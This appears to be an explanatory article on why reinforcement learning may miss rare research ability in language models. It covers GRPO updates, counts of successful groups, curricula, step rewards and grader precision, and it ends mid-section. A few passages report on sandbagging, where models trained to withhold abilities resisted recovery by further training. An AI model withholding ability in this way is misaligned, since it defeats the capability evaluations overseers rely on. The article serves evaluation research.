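# Why reinforcement learning may fail to bring out research ability that a language model already has, and how to test for it

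## The claim, and the background needed to judge it

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, rely on it heavily, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Scientific research is a harder case. Reinforcement learning builds only on good work that the model happens to produce during training and that the scoring identifies as good. So a model that is capable of good research might still appear incapable of it after a great deal of reinforcement learning.

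Suppose a laboratory has a model write a thousand research proposals. One is excellent, several hundred are competent but dull, and the rest contain mistakes that take an expert an afternoon to find. Nobody knows which proposal is excellent, or even that one is. An evaluator who reads twenty at random has a 2% chance of reading the excellent one, and she may not recognize it if she does, so she will probably report that the model cannot do research.

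Whether she is wrong depends partly on what research ability is. It is the ability to find, choose and carry out work that yields new and correct results, which includes judging which ideas are worth pursuing. A model that writes one excellent proposal in a thousand, and cannot tell which, has at most part of that ability. If success is rare enough, calling it an ability means nothing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that even random strings of words would hit on a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries. One in a thousand is far more frequent than that, and a laboratory could generate a thousand proposals and use the good one if it had a way to find it.

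The question matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities before release. One such test, described in *Exploration Hacking*, a study of models that resist reinforcement learning, is to train the model towards a dangerous skill and see how far it gets. Elicitation means any method meant to make a model show the most it can do, such as prompting, repeated sampling, tools or further training. A reassuring test result is informative only if the elicitation was thorough. Forecasts of automated research have a similar weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that many of them rely on evaluations that cover narrow tasks with easily verified answers. If models have research ability that these tests miss, a better way of selecting their output could bring it into use suddenly.

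There is also the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making such systems reliably behave as their developers intend. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried AI agents on ten alignment failures and reports that, on deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. That comparison was based on a benchmark score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is hopeful about the wider plan but says that one of its main conditions is being able to evaluate the research, especially work that nobody can test empirically or check by formal methods.

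### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is a network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may add a second question, as if continuing an exam paper.

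In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how much a model's score can depend on the format of the prompt. They tested an open mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five benchmarks in several formats. It averaged 38.2% correct when given the bare question, but 0.0% when the same weights were given the question in a template that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used to train a reasoning model. An evaluator who had tried only the template would have concluded that the model could not do mathematics, and would have missed a latent ability, meaning one that the weights already support but that ordinary use and testing do not show. A change of format was enough to bring out this ability, but we should not expect research ability to be so easy to uncover.

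A model draws each next word at random from the probabilities it has computed, so its attempts at the same problem can differ. An attempt is one complete try at one problem; papers also call it a rollout, a sample or a trajectory. The success rate, p, is the chance that a single attempt at a given problem truly succeeds, whatever score it receives. The score comes from a grader, which can be wrong. The grader may be a test suite, a proof checker, a human expert or another model.

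In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check grades the model's answers. In the usual form, as Yue and colleagues describe it, the check returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For mathematics it compares the answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. RLVR trains the model only on its own attempts, whereas pretraining could use the work of good mathematicians even if the model could not yet imitate them.

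### One training step

The best-known algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each step, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, 64 in the original work, and the grader scores each attempt. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the words in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the words in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. PPO, an older method, trained a second network to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of computing.

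Liu and colleagues argue that the division gives undue weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and they leave it out. Their version is the easier one to follow by hand. Take four attempts at one problem, of which the third succeeds:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Advantage | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

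The step makes the third attempt more likely and the other three less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) would give advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, which are larger in magnitude but have the same signs.

If all four attempts fail, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. One attempt may have been a single slip away from a correct proof while another was gibberish, but the algorithm treats them the same, and the model learns nothing from the group. The original GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. When all the scores in a group are equal, only this penalty contributes to the update, and it pulls the model back towards the reference copy.

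Four successes cancel out in the same way. *DAPO* (2025), a later system, therefore discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, hard problems will mostly be discarded and training will narrow to problems of medium difficulty.

Training therefore strengthens a rare skill through successful groups, in which at least one attempt shows the skill and scores above the group's average. The calculation uses the scores even when they are wrong. If the third attempt above were the excellent one, but the grader mistakenly gave it 0 and gave the second attempt 1, the excellent attempt would receive −0.25 and become less likely.

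### The argument

The argument about hidden research ability seems to have no single author. Its parts come from the machine-learning literature and writing on AI safety, and they fit together as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that occurs in an attempt and that the grader scores well.
2. Good research may be rare among a model's attempts.
3. Good research is hard to recognise, so a grader may miss it when it does occur.
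4. Therefore, if a model fails to improve at research under reinforcement learning, that does not prove that it lacks the ability.

The core of premise 1 is arithmetic, and the four zeros are enough to prove it. Liu and colleagues also conclude that if a model never samples a correct answer, reinforcement learning has no reward signal with which to improve it. But how far learning spreads from one task to another is an empirical question, so the premise needs care on that point.

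Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will do. They controlled how often the pretraining text showed the switch from key to hammer at the right moment. When the switch made up 1 in 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs on the standard budget learned it. The training even removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the base model had given the hammer, because it went on rewarding the key. (A larger budget did help, as a count of expected successful groups had predicted.)

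In another run, however, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles, yet its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. Success on other obstacles had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. Premise 1 therefore holds for a skill but is too strong when applied to a particular action. In the same way, training on mathematics and code could improve a model's research even if the training data contained no research successes. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models, because the puzzles were artificial, the largest model had 85 million parameters, and the experiments covered only variants of GRPO.

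A related dispute is whether RLVR mostly makes solutions that the model could already reach more frequent, without adding new ones. This is called sharpening. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Yue and colleagues found that trained models score higher than their base models when k is small but lower when k is large, which fits sharpening. If that holds generally, a base model's success over many attempts is important evidence of what training could bring out.

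Premise 2 is entirely empirical and has the weakest support of the three. One reason to believe it is that pretraining rewards the likely continuation over the best one. In the puzzle experiments, the base models switched tools about as often as their training text did. If large models resemble their training text in the same way, excellent proposals will be roughly as rare in their output as in print, but that is an extrapolation from a toy setting. Measuring p directly for research would require grading a great many attempts, and grading is in short supply. If p is one in a thousand, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 6% of the time. Rare-success search means making enough attempts for a rare success to occur at all.

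Premise 3 concerns the detection problem, which is telling a true success from the many failures that resemble it. This premise is also empirical, but the evidence is better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can verify and agree on the outcome of a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some of them. The paper counts deciding which research directions deserve resources as one of the tasks where judgement is flawed in this way.

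That decision also comes before there is any result to check. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers. Each pair sets a direction that the paper's authors recommended against a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight models chose the recommended direction in both orders of presentation for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In a small pilot, people saw each pair in only one order and chose the recommended direction in 58 of 95 answers (61%), where guessing would give 50%. The two sets of figures are not comparable, and researchers can be wrong about what should follow their own paper. But a grader built on human choices like these would have rather little agreement to work from.

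Executing a research idea gives a firmer verdict on it but takes much more effort. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), qualified researchers recruited for the study executed ideas from people and from models, and the paper stresses how much labour, time and computing this took. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier expert reviews that model-written ideas often look convincing but prove ineffective when people try them, so skipping execution is risky. A grader's precision, the share of attempts scored as successes that actually are successes, is therefore important.

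Si and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the argument. They built a system that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the code and returns the measured result. They then used that result as the reward for training Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. The average idea improved, but the best idea did not. The model's proposals became less varied, converging on a few ideas that were easy to implement. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same kind of training, in which scoring one batch of ideas took 256 graphics processors in one setting and 1,024 in the other.

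Groups of four zeros cannot explain that outcome, because the reward was a measured performance and most groups would have contained some differences to learn from. But even a good idea scored 0 if its code failed to run, while an easy idea that reliably did slightly better than average repeatedly received a positive advantage. Training can therefore favor common, adequate ideas over rare, excellent ones even when the grader measures performance accurately.

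Conclusion 4 follows from premise 1 together with either premise 2 or premise 3. The conclusion is modest, because a model with no research ability would also fail to improve, so the failure is not evidence of hidden ability. How strongly the failure counts against the model having the ability depends on how likely the training was to produce a success, and to credit it, if the ability was there. If both were very likely, the failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

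### Four explanations of a poor result

Suppose the laboratory trains its model for a month and the proposals don't improve. There are four possible explanations, which differ in what the model's attempts contain and what would change the result.

| Explanation | What the attempts contain | Effect of many more attempts | Effect of a better grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | No true successes, beyond flukes | None | None |
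| Successes are too rare to be seen | Perhaps one in many thousands | A success eventually occurs | None until one occurs |
| Successes are present but not recognised | True successes with the scores of failures | More successes that nobody notices | The successes come to light |
| The model withholds the ability | Worse work than the model could produce | Little, while the withholding lasts | Little, for the same reason |

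More than one of these causes can be present at once. A model may rarely produce good proposals and also be trained with a poor grader. A lab that fixes only one of these problems will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

Withholding is the hardest to distinguish from a lack of ability, because the successes fail to appear in either case. *Exploration Hacking* trained models to underperform in targeted ways, then tested whether further reinforcement learning could recover the hidden abilities. Often it could not, though unrelated skills stayed intact. Because these models were deliberately trained to withhold, the experiment shows that withholding can defeat reinforcement learning, but not how often a model would start withholding without such training.

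## Estimating whether training would ever see a success

Before training starts, an evaluator can estimate how likely a run is to produce successes, and therefore how strongly a failed run would be evidence that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator needs the success rate (p), the number of attempts per group (N), and the number of groups in the run.

### The calculation

1. Estimate p by having the base model attempt the problems many times and counting the true successes.
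2. Work out how often a group would contain a success. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.
3. Multiply that probability by the number of groups in the run. This gives the expected number of successful groups.

If the model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts and each group has 16 attempts, 0.8% of groups, or about one in 125, contain a success. For p this small, that fraction is nearly N × p, because a group hardly ever contains two successes. In the experiment described below, 35 groups with a success gave even odds of learning. To expect that many, the run needs about 4,400 groups, or 70,000 attempts.

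Whether that is affordable depends on the task. If an attempt costs 10 cents, as a short mathematics problem might, 70,000 attempts cost $7,000. If an attempt is a small research project that uses $300 of computing, the same number costs $21 million. Both prices are illustrative, but the gap between them is realistic enough to matter. A laboratory that spends $300,000 on the research projects gets 1,000 attempts and can expect, on average, half a successful group. There is a 61% chance that none of the attempts succeeds, so if the model fails to improve, the laboratory learns very little about what the model can do.

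Estimating p takes many attempts when p is small. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needs before its first success, up to a limit of 256, and average over three rounds. A problem with p = 1/2,000 has an 88% chance of producing no success in a round of 256, so this scheme would usually group it with the problems that the model cannot solve at all. At this rate, an evaluator who wants to see ten successes, which is still a rough basis for an estimate, should expect to need about 20,000 attempts, equivalent to more than a quarter of the training run she is planning.

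The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every problem, which is rarely true. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the usual situation with eight attempts per question: the hard question gets no correct answer and contributes nothing, while the easy one gets more attempts than it needs. If a model solves one of a thousand research problems half the time and never solves the rest, its average success rate is again 1/2,000. But only groups on that one problem ever succeed, so the share of successful groups is 0.1% instead of 0.8%. Reaching an expected 35 successful groups would then take 560,000 attempts, eight times as many as before. Calculating the chance of a successful group for each problem separately and adding the results avoids this error.

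Groups without a mixture of successes and failures are common even in ordinary training. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls them silent groups and calculates that, with eight attempts per group, 99% of groups carry a signal when p is one half but only 34% do when p is 5%. Ordinary GRPO solves only about 35% of the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) within 16 attempts. Silent groups also shrink the gradient that updates the weights, because it is averaged over every attempt in the batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that the gradient is halved when half the attempts have zero advantage. In the agent training that the paper measured, about 40% of attempts had zero advantage.

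### An experiment that tests the count

The figure of 35 comes from the key-and-hammer puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. The key fails one time in five even when the lock is unchanged. The player sees the word "nothing" after every failure, so they cannot tell bad luck from a changed lock. If 5% of locks have changed, one failure with the key raises the probability of a changed lock to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. With one try left, the hammer is the better choice if that probability is above about 44%. The ideal player therefore switches to the hammer after the key fails twice, and reinforcement learning has to train the model to switch at the right moment.

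The researchers trained each set of models on 9 million games. They controlled how rare the skill was by mixing games from a player who switched at sensible times with games from a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Depending on the mix, between one in 23 and one in 23,000 of the decisions after two failures were switches to the hammer. The researchers could also compute a model's chance of a winning switch from the probabilities it assigned to the hammer, without having to sample until it chose the hammer. This calculation isn't possible for research, because nobody can list in advance the texts that would count as excellent proposals.

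The standard training run had 102,400 attempts. A run "took off" if the model learned to switch tools on more than half of the nine obstacles in the test. Of 210 runs at various levels of rarity, the model learned to switch on none of the obstacles in 138, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in 19. The researchers suggest that most runs were all or nothing because a success on any obstacle would strengthen a general habit of trying the other tool, but they did not look inside the models to check.

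What separated the runs that took off from those that did not was, to a large extent, the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, half took off when the expected number was about 35, one in ten when it was about 10, and nine in ten when it was about 80. The fitted curve, with D for the expected number, is

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D)).

If the same curve held for the research model above, raising its chance of a success from 50% to 90% would take about 160,000 attempts. That would cost $16,000 at $0.10 per attempt, or $48 million at $300 per attempt.

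The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts because one winner is enough for a group to push the model towards the hammer, and a second winner in the same group adds little. Nine runs in ten took off when the researchers divided the standard budget into groups of 4, but only one in ten did when they used groups of 256. The models found the hammer about as often in both cases, but with groups of 256 the winners were bunched together in fewer groups.

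*sGPO* (2026) recommends using the smallest group that still produces a success. When only one of G attempts succeeds, its advantage is √(G − 1), the largest possible for that group size. Aiming for one success per group means about 1/p attempts per group, or 2,000 in the running example. By the puzzle experiment's count, groups that large are wasteful, because 35 successful groups would take about 110,000 attempts, compared with 70,000 for much smaller groups. Once the group is much smaller than 1/p, shrinking it further makes almost no difference.

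A repeated problem counts as a new group. Showing the model the same 400 problems eight times each, instead of once, raised the number of runs that took off from one in ten to all ten. The extra training steps did not cause this, since spreading 1,600 problems over four times as many steps changed nothing. Repetition helped more than the count predicted. With the number of groups held fixed, six runs in ten took off when the model saw each problem once, and all ten did when it saw each problem 32 times. The count uses the base model's success rate, but the model gets better at a problem as it practises it. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about six-fold on problems seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on problems not used in the run.

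The count also suggests that the 90 runs in which the switch appeared in one decision in 232 or fewer failed to learn it because they had too few attempts. When the researchers gave the 1-in-232 case four or eight times the standard budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, close to the predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that half of the runs would need about 40 times the standard budget. An evaluator who had seen only the standard runs would have wrongly reported that reinforcement learning could not teach the skill.

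She should also be slow to start again. The researchers divided a fixed budget equally among different numbers of fresh starts from the base model. At least one run succeeded in nine of ten cases with one start, seven with two, five with four and three with eight, because each restart lost partial progress. Continuing a run that had not yet succeeded worked in 21 of 30 cases, while starting from the base model with the same budget worked in nine of ten, a difference small enough to be chance.

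### Why 35 is not a constant

The threshold depends on the training recipe. The researchers repeated their main tests under twelve variations of their recipe, for a total of 910 runs. In every setting, counting successful groups predicted the outcome better than counting attempts or distinct problems. But a run needed two to three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer, and about one and a half times as many with a penalty for drifting from the base model. They detected no effect of model size between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but when they left one size out and tried to predict its results from the other settings, the prediction failed. Since the rule can't be extended from 10 million parameters to 85 million, it gives no basis for predictions about a model thousands of times larger.

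They did try a larger public model, OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Its single decisions looked much as expected, but it won only 60% of the ordinary games, mostly because it replied with invalid moves. As a result, they could not train it on the puzzles or count its successful groups.

A more basic difference between research and the puzzles is that every success in the puzzles exercises the same habit. A clever proof and a well-designed experiment may have little in common inside a model. If so, successes at one would not help with the other, and the evaluator would need a separate count for each. On the other hand, a large model might generalize more readily and need fewer than 35 successes. The puzzles' reward was also accurate, and scoring errors would make learning harder.

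The expected count of successful groups is still useful when it is very low or very high. If the count is only half a group, the run's failure would be uninformative at any plausible threshold. A run of 64,000 groups of 16 at p = 1/2,000 should produce about 510 successful groups, so failure would be surprising unless the grader was poor or the threshold was more than ten times higher than in the puzzles. For counts in between, an evaluator would do better to measure the threshold on a rare skill she plants in the model herself.

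### What the reward could do in principle

A well-known formula seems to offer a more optimistic answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use it to describe reinforcement learning that maximizes reward while penalizing distance from the base model. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives output y, R(y) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model gives y the probability

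q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows very fast with its reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the total probability of success becomes

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

If β = 0.1, the factor for a success is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With p = 1/2,000, the odds of success rise from 1:1,999 to about 11:1, a probability of 92%. With β = 0.2, the probability would reach only 7%. Li and Liu note that this can make improvement look sudden. A rare behaviour overtakes a common one when its extra reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common behaviour's original probability to the rare one's. Near that point, a small change in either quantity shifts a lot of probability.

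The formula gives the best distribution when the reward of every possible output is known, but the training algorithm has only the scores of the attempts it has sampled. The formula therefore predicts that almost any success, however rare, would become common. With β = 0.04, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mention as a common value, the probability of a success that occurs once in a million attempts would rise above 99.99%. But 100,000 sampled attempts would have about a 90% chance of including no such success, and the large factor in the formula would then have no effect.

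Li and Liu capture this difference with the idea of accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. The support of a probability distribution ordinarily includes everything with a probability above zero. This definition is far too broad for a language model, which gives some tiny probability to a vast number of word sequences, quite possibly including a correct proof of an open conjecture. Li and Liu use "elicitation" for training that makes accessible behaviours more frequent and "capability creation" for training that makes new behaviours accessible.

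They distinguish four regimes:

- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training examples or preferences mainly stabilize it. Following a required format is a typical case.
- In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare in single attempts but appears under heavier sampling. Reward can make it common, provided that the samples include it. The excellent proposal that turns up once in a thousand belongs here.
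- In barrier-crossing discovery, success depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Search, tools or rewards for partial progress have to change how the model gets there.
- In the unsupported regime, the base model gives the behaviour no probability, so there is nothing to sample or strengthen. Progress requires new information or a different model.

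The boundaries depend on the budget. With the same base model, the 1-in-232 switch in the puzzles was out of reach with 102,400 attempts and usually within reach with eight times as many. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no unique estimator, and their paper offers a way to classify cases but no experiments. Whether reinforcement learning does more than elicitation in large models has to be measured. The count of successful groups is a reasonable estimator for a rare success that is complete in a single attempt. It needs to be used more carefully in the third regime, which covers most of what people mean by a research project.

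### Tasks with many steps

A research project succeeds only if a long series of steps goes well. Suppose there are 20 steps, each succeeds independently, and any one failure ruins the project. If the model gets each step right half the time, the project succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the project succeeds 82% of the time.

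| Success rate per step | Success rate for all 20 steps | Attempts needed for 35 successful groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 37 million |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 44,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 12% | 640 |
| 99% | 82% | 560 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 70% makes success on the whole task more than 800 times as frequent. So the base model's success rate on long projects can be a poor guide to what training could achieve. A laboratory that trained only on whole projects would need 37 million attempts, which would cost $11 billion at $300 each. If it could first train the steps separately, where half of all attempts succeed, it might not have to spend that much.

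Assuming that steps are independent can make the estimate of p too low or too high. Researchers often notice a mistake and go back, which makes a real project more likely to succeed than the table suggests. But steps can also be harder in sequence than on their own. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next question. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems. If the steps were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Multiplying the step rates would therefore have overestimated p almost threefold for chains of three. The researchers attribute the gap to skills that a chain requires and a single problem doesn't, such as keeping track of earlier results.

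### Starting with easier problems

A curriculum is a training plan that moves from easier problems to harder ones. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. Each stage made the next one easier to learn. Training on chains of up to three raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any of that length. After the full curriculum, it solved 9.8% of chains of five, up from 3.6%. A model trained only on chains of five, with the same amount of computing, solved 1.5%.

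They also derived why this should happen in a simplified model of training. In that model, the ratio of learning signal to noise is proportional to the batch size times the chance of success. Training directly on the full task therefore needs a batch that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. With a curriculum, the batch grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because at each stage the model has already mastered everything but the last step. The derivation assumes that each depth has its own parameters and that the model does not forget earlier stages, so the result is best read as explaining the direction of the effect.

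Adding easier problems to training can help a model learn hard ones that the base model never solves. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model star-shaped networks with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. The model never produced a correct path during ordinary reinforcement learning and did not learn the task. When they replaced half of the training problems with smaller networks, with five branches of five points each, the model learned to solve the large ones as well.

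The choice of easier problem mattered. Training on networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. Training on networks whose branches had only two points did not help either, because a simple lookup solves them. Both shortcuts fail on the large networks. Training on a mix of all the sizes worked, which is useful when it is unclear beforehand which easy problems teach the right habit.

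That recipe did not work on the chained mathematics problems, where a model trained on a uniform mixture of lengths solved no chains of five. But its success on chains of two also fell from 35.1% to 12.7% with this training, so something besides the order of the problems may have gone wrong. Both experiments used small models and artificial tasks.

A curriculum also needs a way to grade the easier problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) presents a theory of splitting long problems into blocks that a model already handles reliably. Its method relies on every step following the same rule, so the checker for the whole problem can also check any block. Research doesn't have this property; for example, a test of whether a finished drug works can't grade the choice of which protein to study.

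### Rewarding intermediate steps

The alternative is to keep the long task and reward partial progress. In the simplified analysis by Motwani and colleagues, rewarding each correct step gives the same saving as a curriculum. Experimental results are mixed and seem to depend on where the step rewards come from.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried two methods that value a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. They estimated that chance by having the model complete the task several times from that step. If no completion succeeds, every step has a value of zero and the model has nothing to learn from. When stronger models completed the task instead, 50% to 60% of steps received a signal, but the trained model still failed, often lapsing into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that steps useful to the stronger models did little to help the weaker one.

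Partial credit from outside the model has worked better. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming puzzles in an invented language. The model had never written a program that passed all the tests, even with 128 attempts per test problem. Rewarding only complete success did not improve it. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing everything. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete success in a model already trained on partial credit. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

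The partial reward made complete successes frequent enough for the strict reward to reinforce them, but it did not teach the solution by itself. The long flat stretch could have misled evaluators, because the model would have seemed unable to learn the task if they had stopped after 300 steps.

A badly designed step reward can encourage the wrong behavior. *ViStep-RL* (2026) trained agents that act on images in long tasks and compared two rewards based on the same measure of progress. One rewarded total progress so far at every step, so an agent could be rewarded again for work it had already done. The other rewarded only the change in progress since the last step. Agents rewarded for the change fully completed 25.8% of 500 tasks, against 22.6% for those rewarded for the total. The gain is modest, but chance would not easily explain it.

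For agents, the environment can often supply the milestones. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) detects them from visible changes, such as an object being picked up in a simulated household, with no human labels or second model. Some parts of research have similar milestones, such as code running without crashing, a replication matching the published number, or a proof checker accepting a lemma. Choosing a promising direction has no such milestone, because nothing observable changes at the moment a researcher chooses well.

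Whether training improves that choice then depends on how well the model carries out the rest of the project. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses this by dividing the chance of final success when the model makes a given choice by the chance when it does not. The expected update strengthens the choice if this ratio is above 1 and weakens it if the ratio is below 1. Suppose the model brings an ambitious idea to a verified result 5% of the time, while its safe ideas work out 40% of the time. The ratio is about 0.13, so training on final results would make the ambitious idea rarer. If practice on the individual steps raised those figures to 60% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.2, and training on the same reward would make the ambitious idea more common.

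## What scoring errors do to rare successes

The estimates so far assume a grader that is always right. Real graders reject some true successes and accept some failures. When successes are rare, accepting failures does far more damage, because the grader has so many more failures to misjudge.

### The precision calculation

Let h be the grader's hit rate, the chance that it accepts a true success, and let f be its false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a failure. Precision, the share of accepted attempts that truly succeed, is then

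precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the grader's hit rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 succeed, and the grader accepts 90 of them. The other 99,900 fail, and the grader accepts 4,995 of those. Only 90 of the 5,085 accepted attempts succeeded, so the precision is 1.8%.

A grader that judges 95% of both successes and failures correctly has 95% precision on a task that the model solves half the time, meaning that 95% of the attempts it accepts are real successes. When only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,100 for precision to reach even 50%. To be reasonably sure that the grader was that good, an evaluator would have to run it on more than 3,000 known failures without a single acceptance. The hit rate, which is the share of real successes that the grader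 accepts, is harder to measure because the evaluator has hardly any known successes. She could use excellent proposals by human researchers instead, but the model's best work may look different.

A precision of 1.8% still saves labour. An expert who reads only the accepted proposals finds about one true success in every 56, compared with one in every 1,000 for an expert who reads them all. If each proposal takes an afternoon to read, finding one true success takes about 11 working weeks instead of four years.

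Many published error rates are worse than the ones in this example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one of these, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model grading answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At one success in 1,000, its precision would be 0.25%. Another grader in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its precision would be 3.0%, about twelve times higher, even though it misses more than twice as many successes.

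The evaluator could also require a second grader to accept an attempt. If the graders' errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the attempt is a true success by h/f, which is 18 here. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 56 with one grader, 1 to 3 with two and 6 to 1 with three, but requiring all three to accept keeps only 73% of the true successes.

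Nearly all of the benefit of using several graders depends on their errors being independent. The middle column below shows the results if each grader still accepts 5% of failures, but one failure in 100 is convincing enough to fool every grader.

| Graders that must all accept | Precision, independent errors | Precision, 1 failure in 100 fools all | Precision, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
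| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 6.8% | 1.8% |

In the middle column, adding more graders could not raise the precision above 9.1%, even if they never rejected a success. Copies of one model, or several models with similar training, are likely to share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

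### Random errors in training

In the one-grader example, 98% of the reward goes to failures. Whether training makes failures more common depends on which failures the grader accepts.

Suppose first that the errors are random, so every failure has the same 5% chance of passing, whatever it contains. Successes then score 0.90 on average and failures 0.05. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on the difference h − f, known as Youden's index or J. Subtracting the group's average score removes whatever all the attempts have in common, so the expected push towards success is what it would be without errors, multiplied by J. Here J is 0.85, so the push is only 15% weaker, even though the precision is 1.8%.

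In groups of 16, about 1.6% of groups contain a success and 56% contain at least one accepted failure, so most updates reward a failure. But random errors reward different failures each time, so their effects tend to cancel. In the idealized equations of Rad and colleagues, training with any J above zero eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, but takes longer. At zero the model drifts, and below zero training makes it worse. In their experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programs with corrupted scores, training also switched from helping to hurting at zero.

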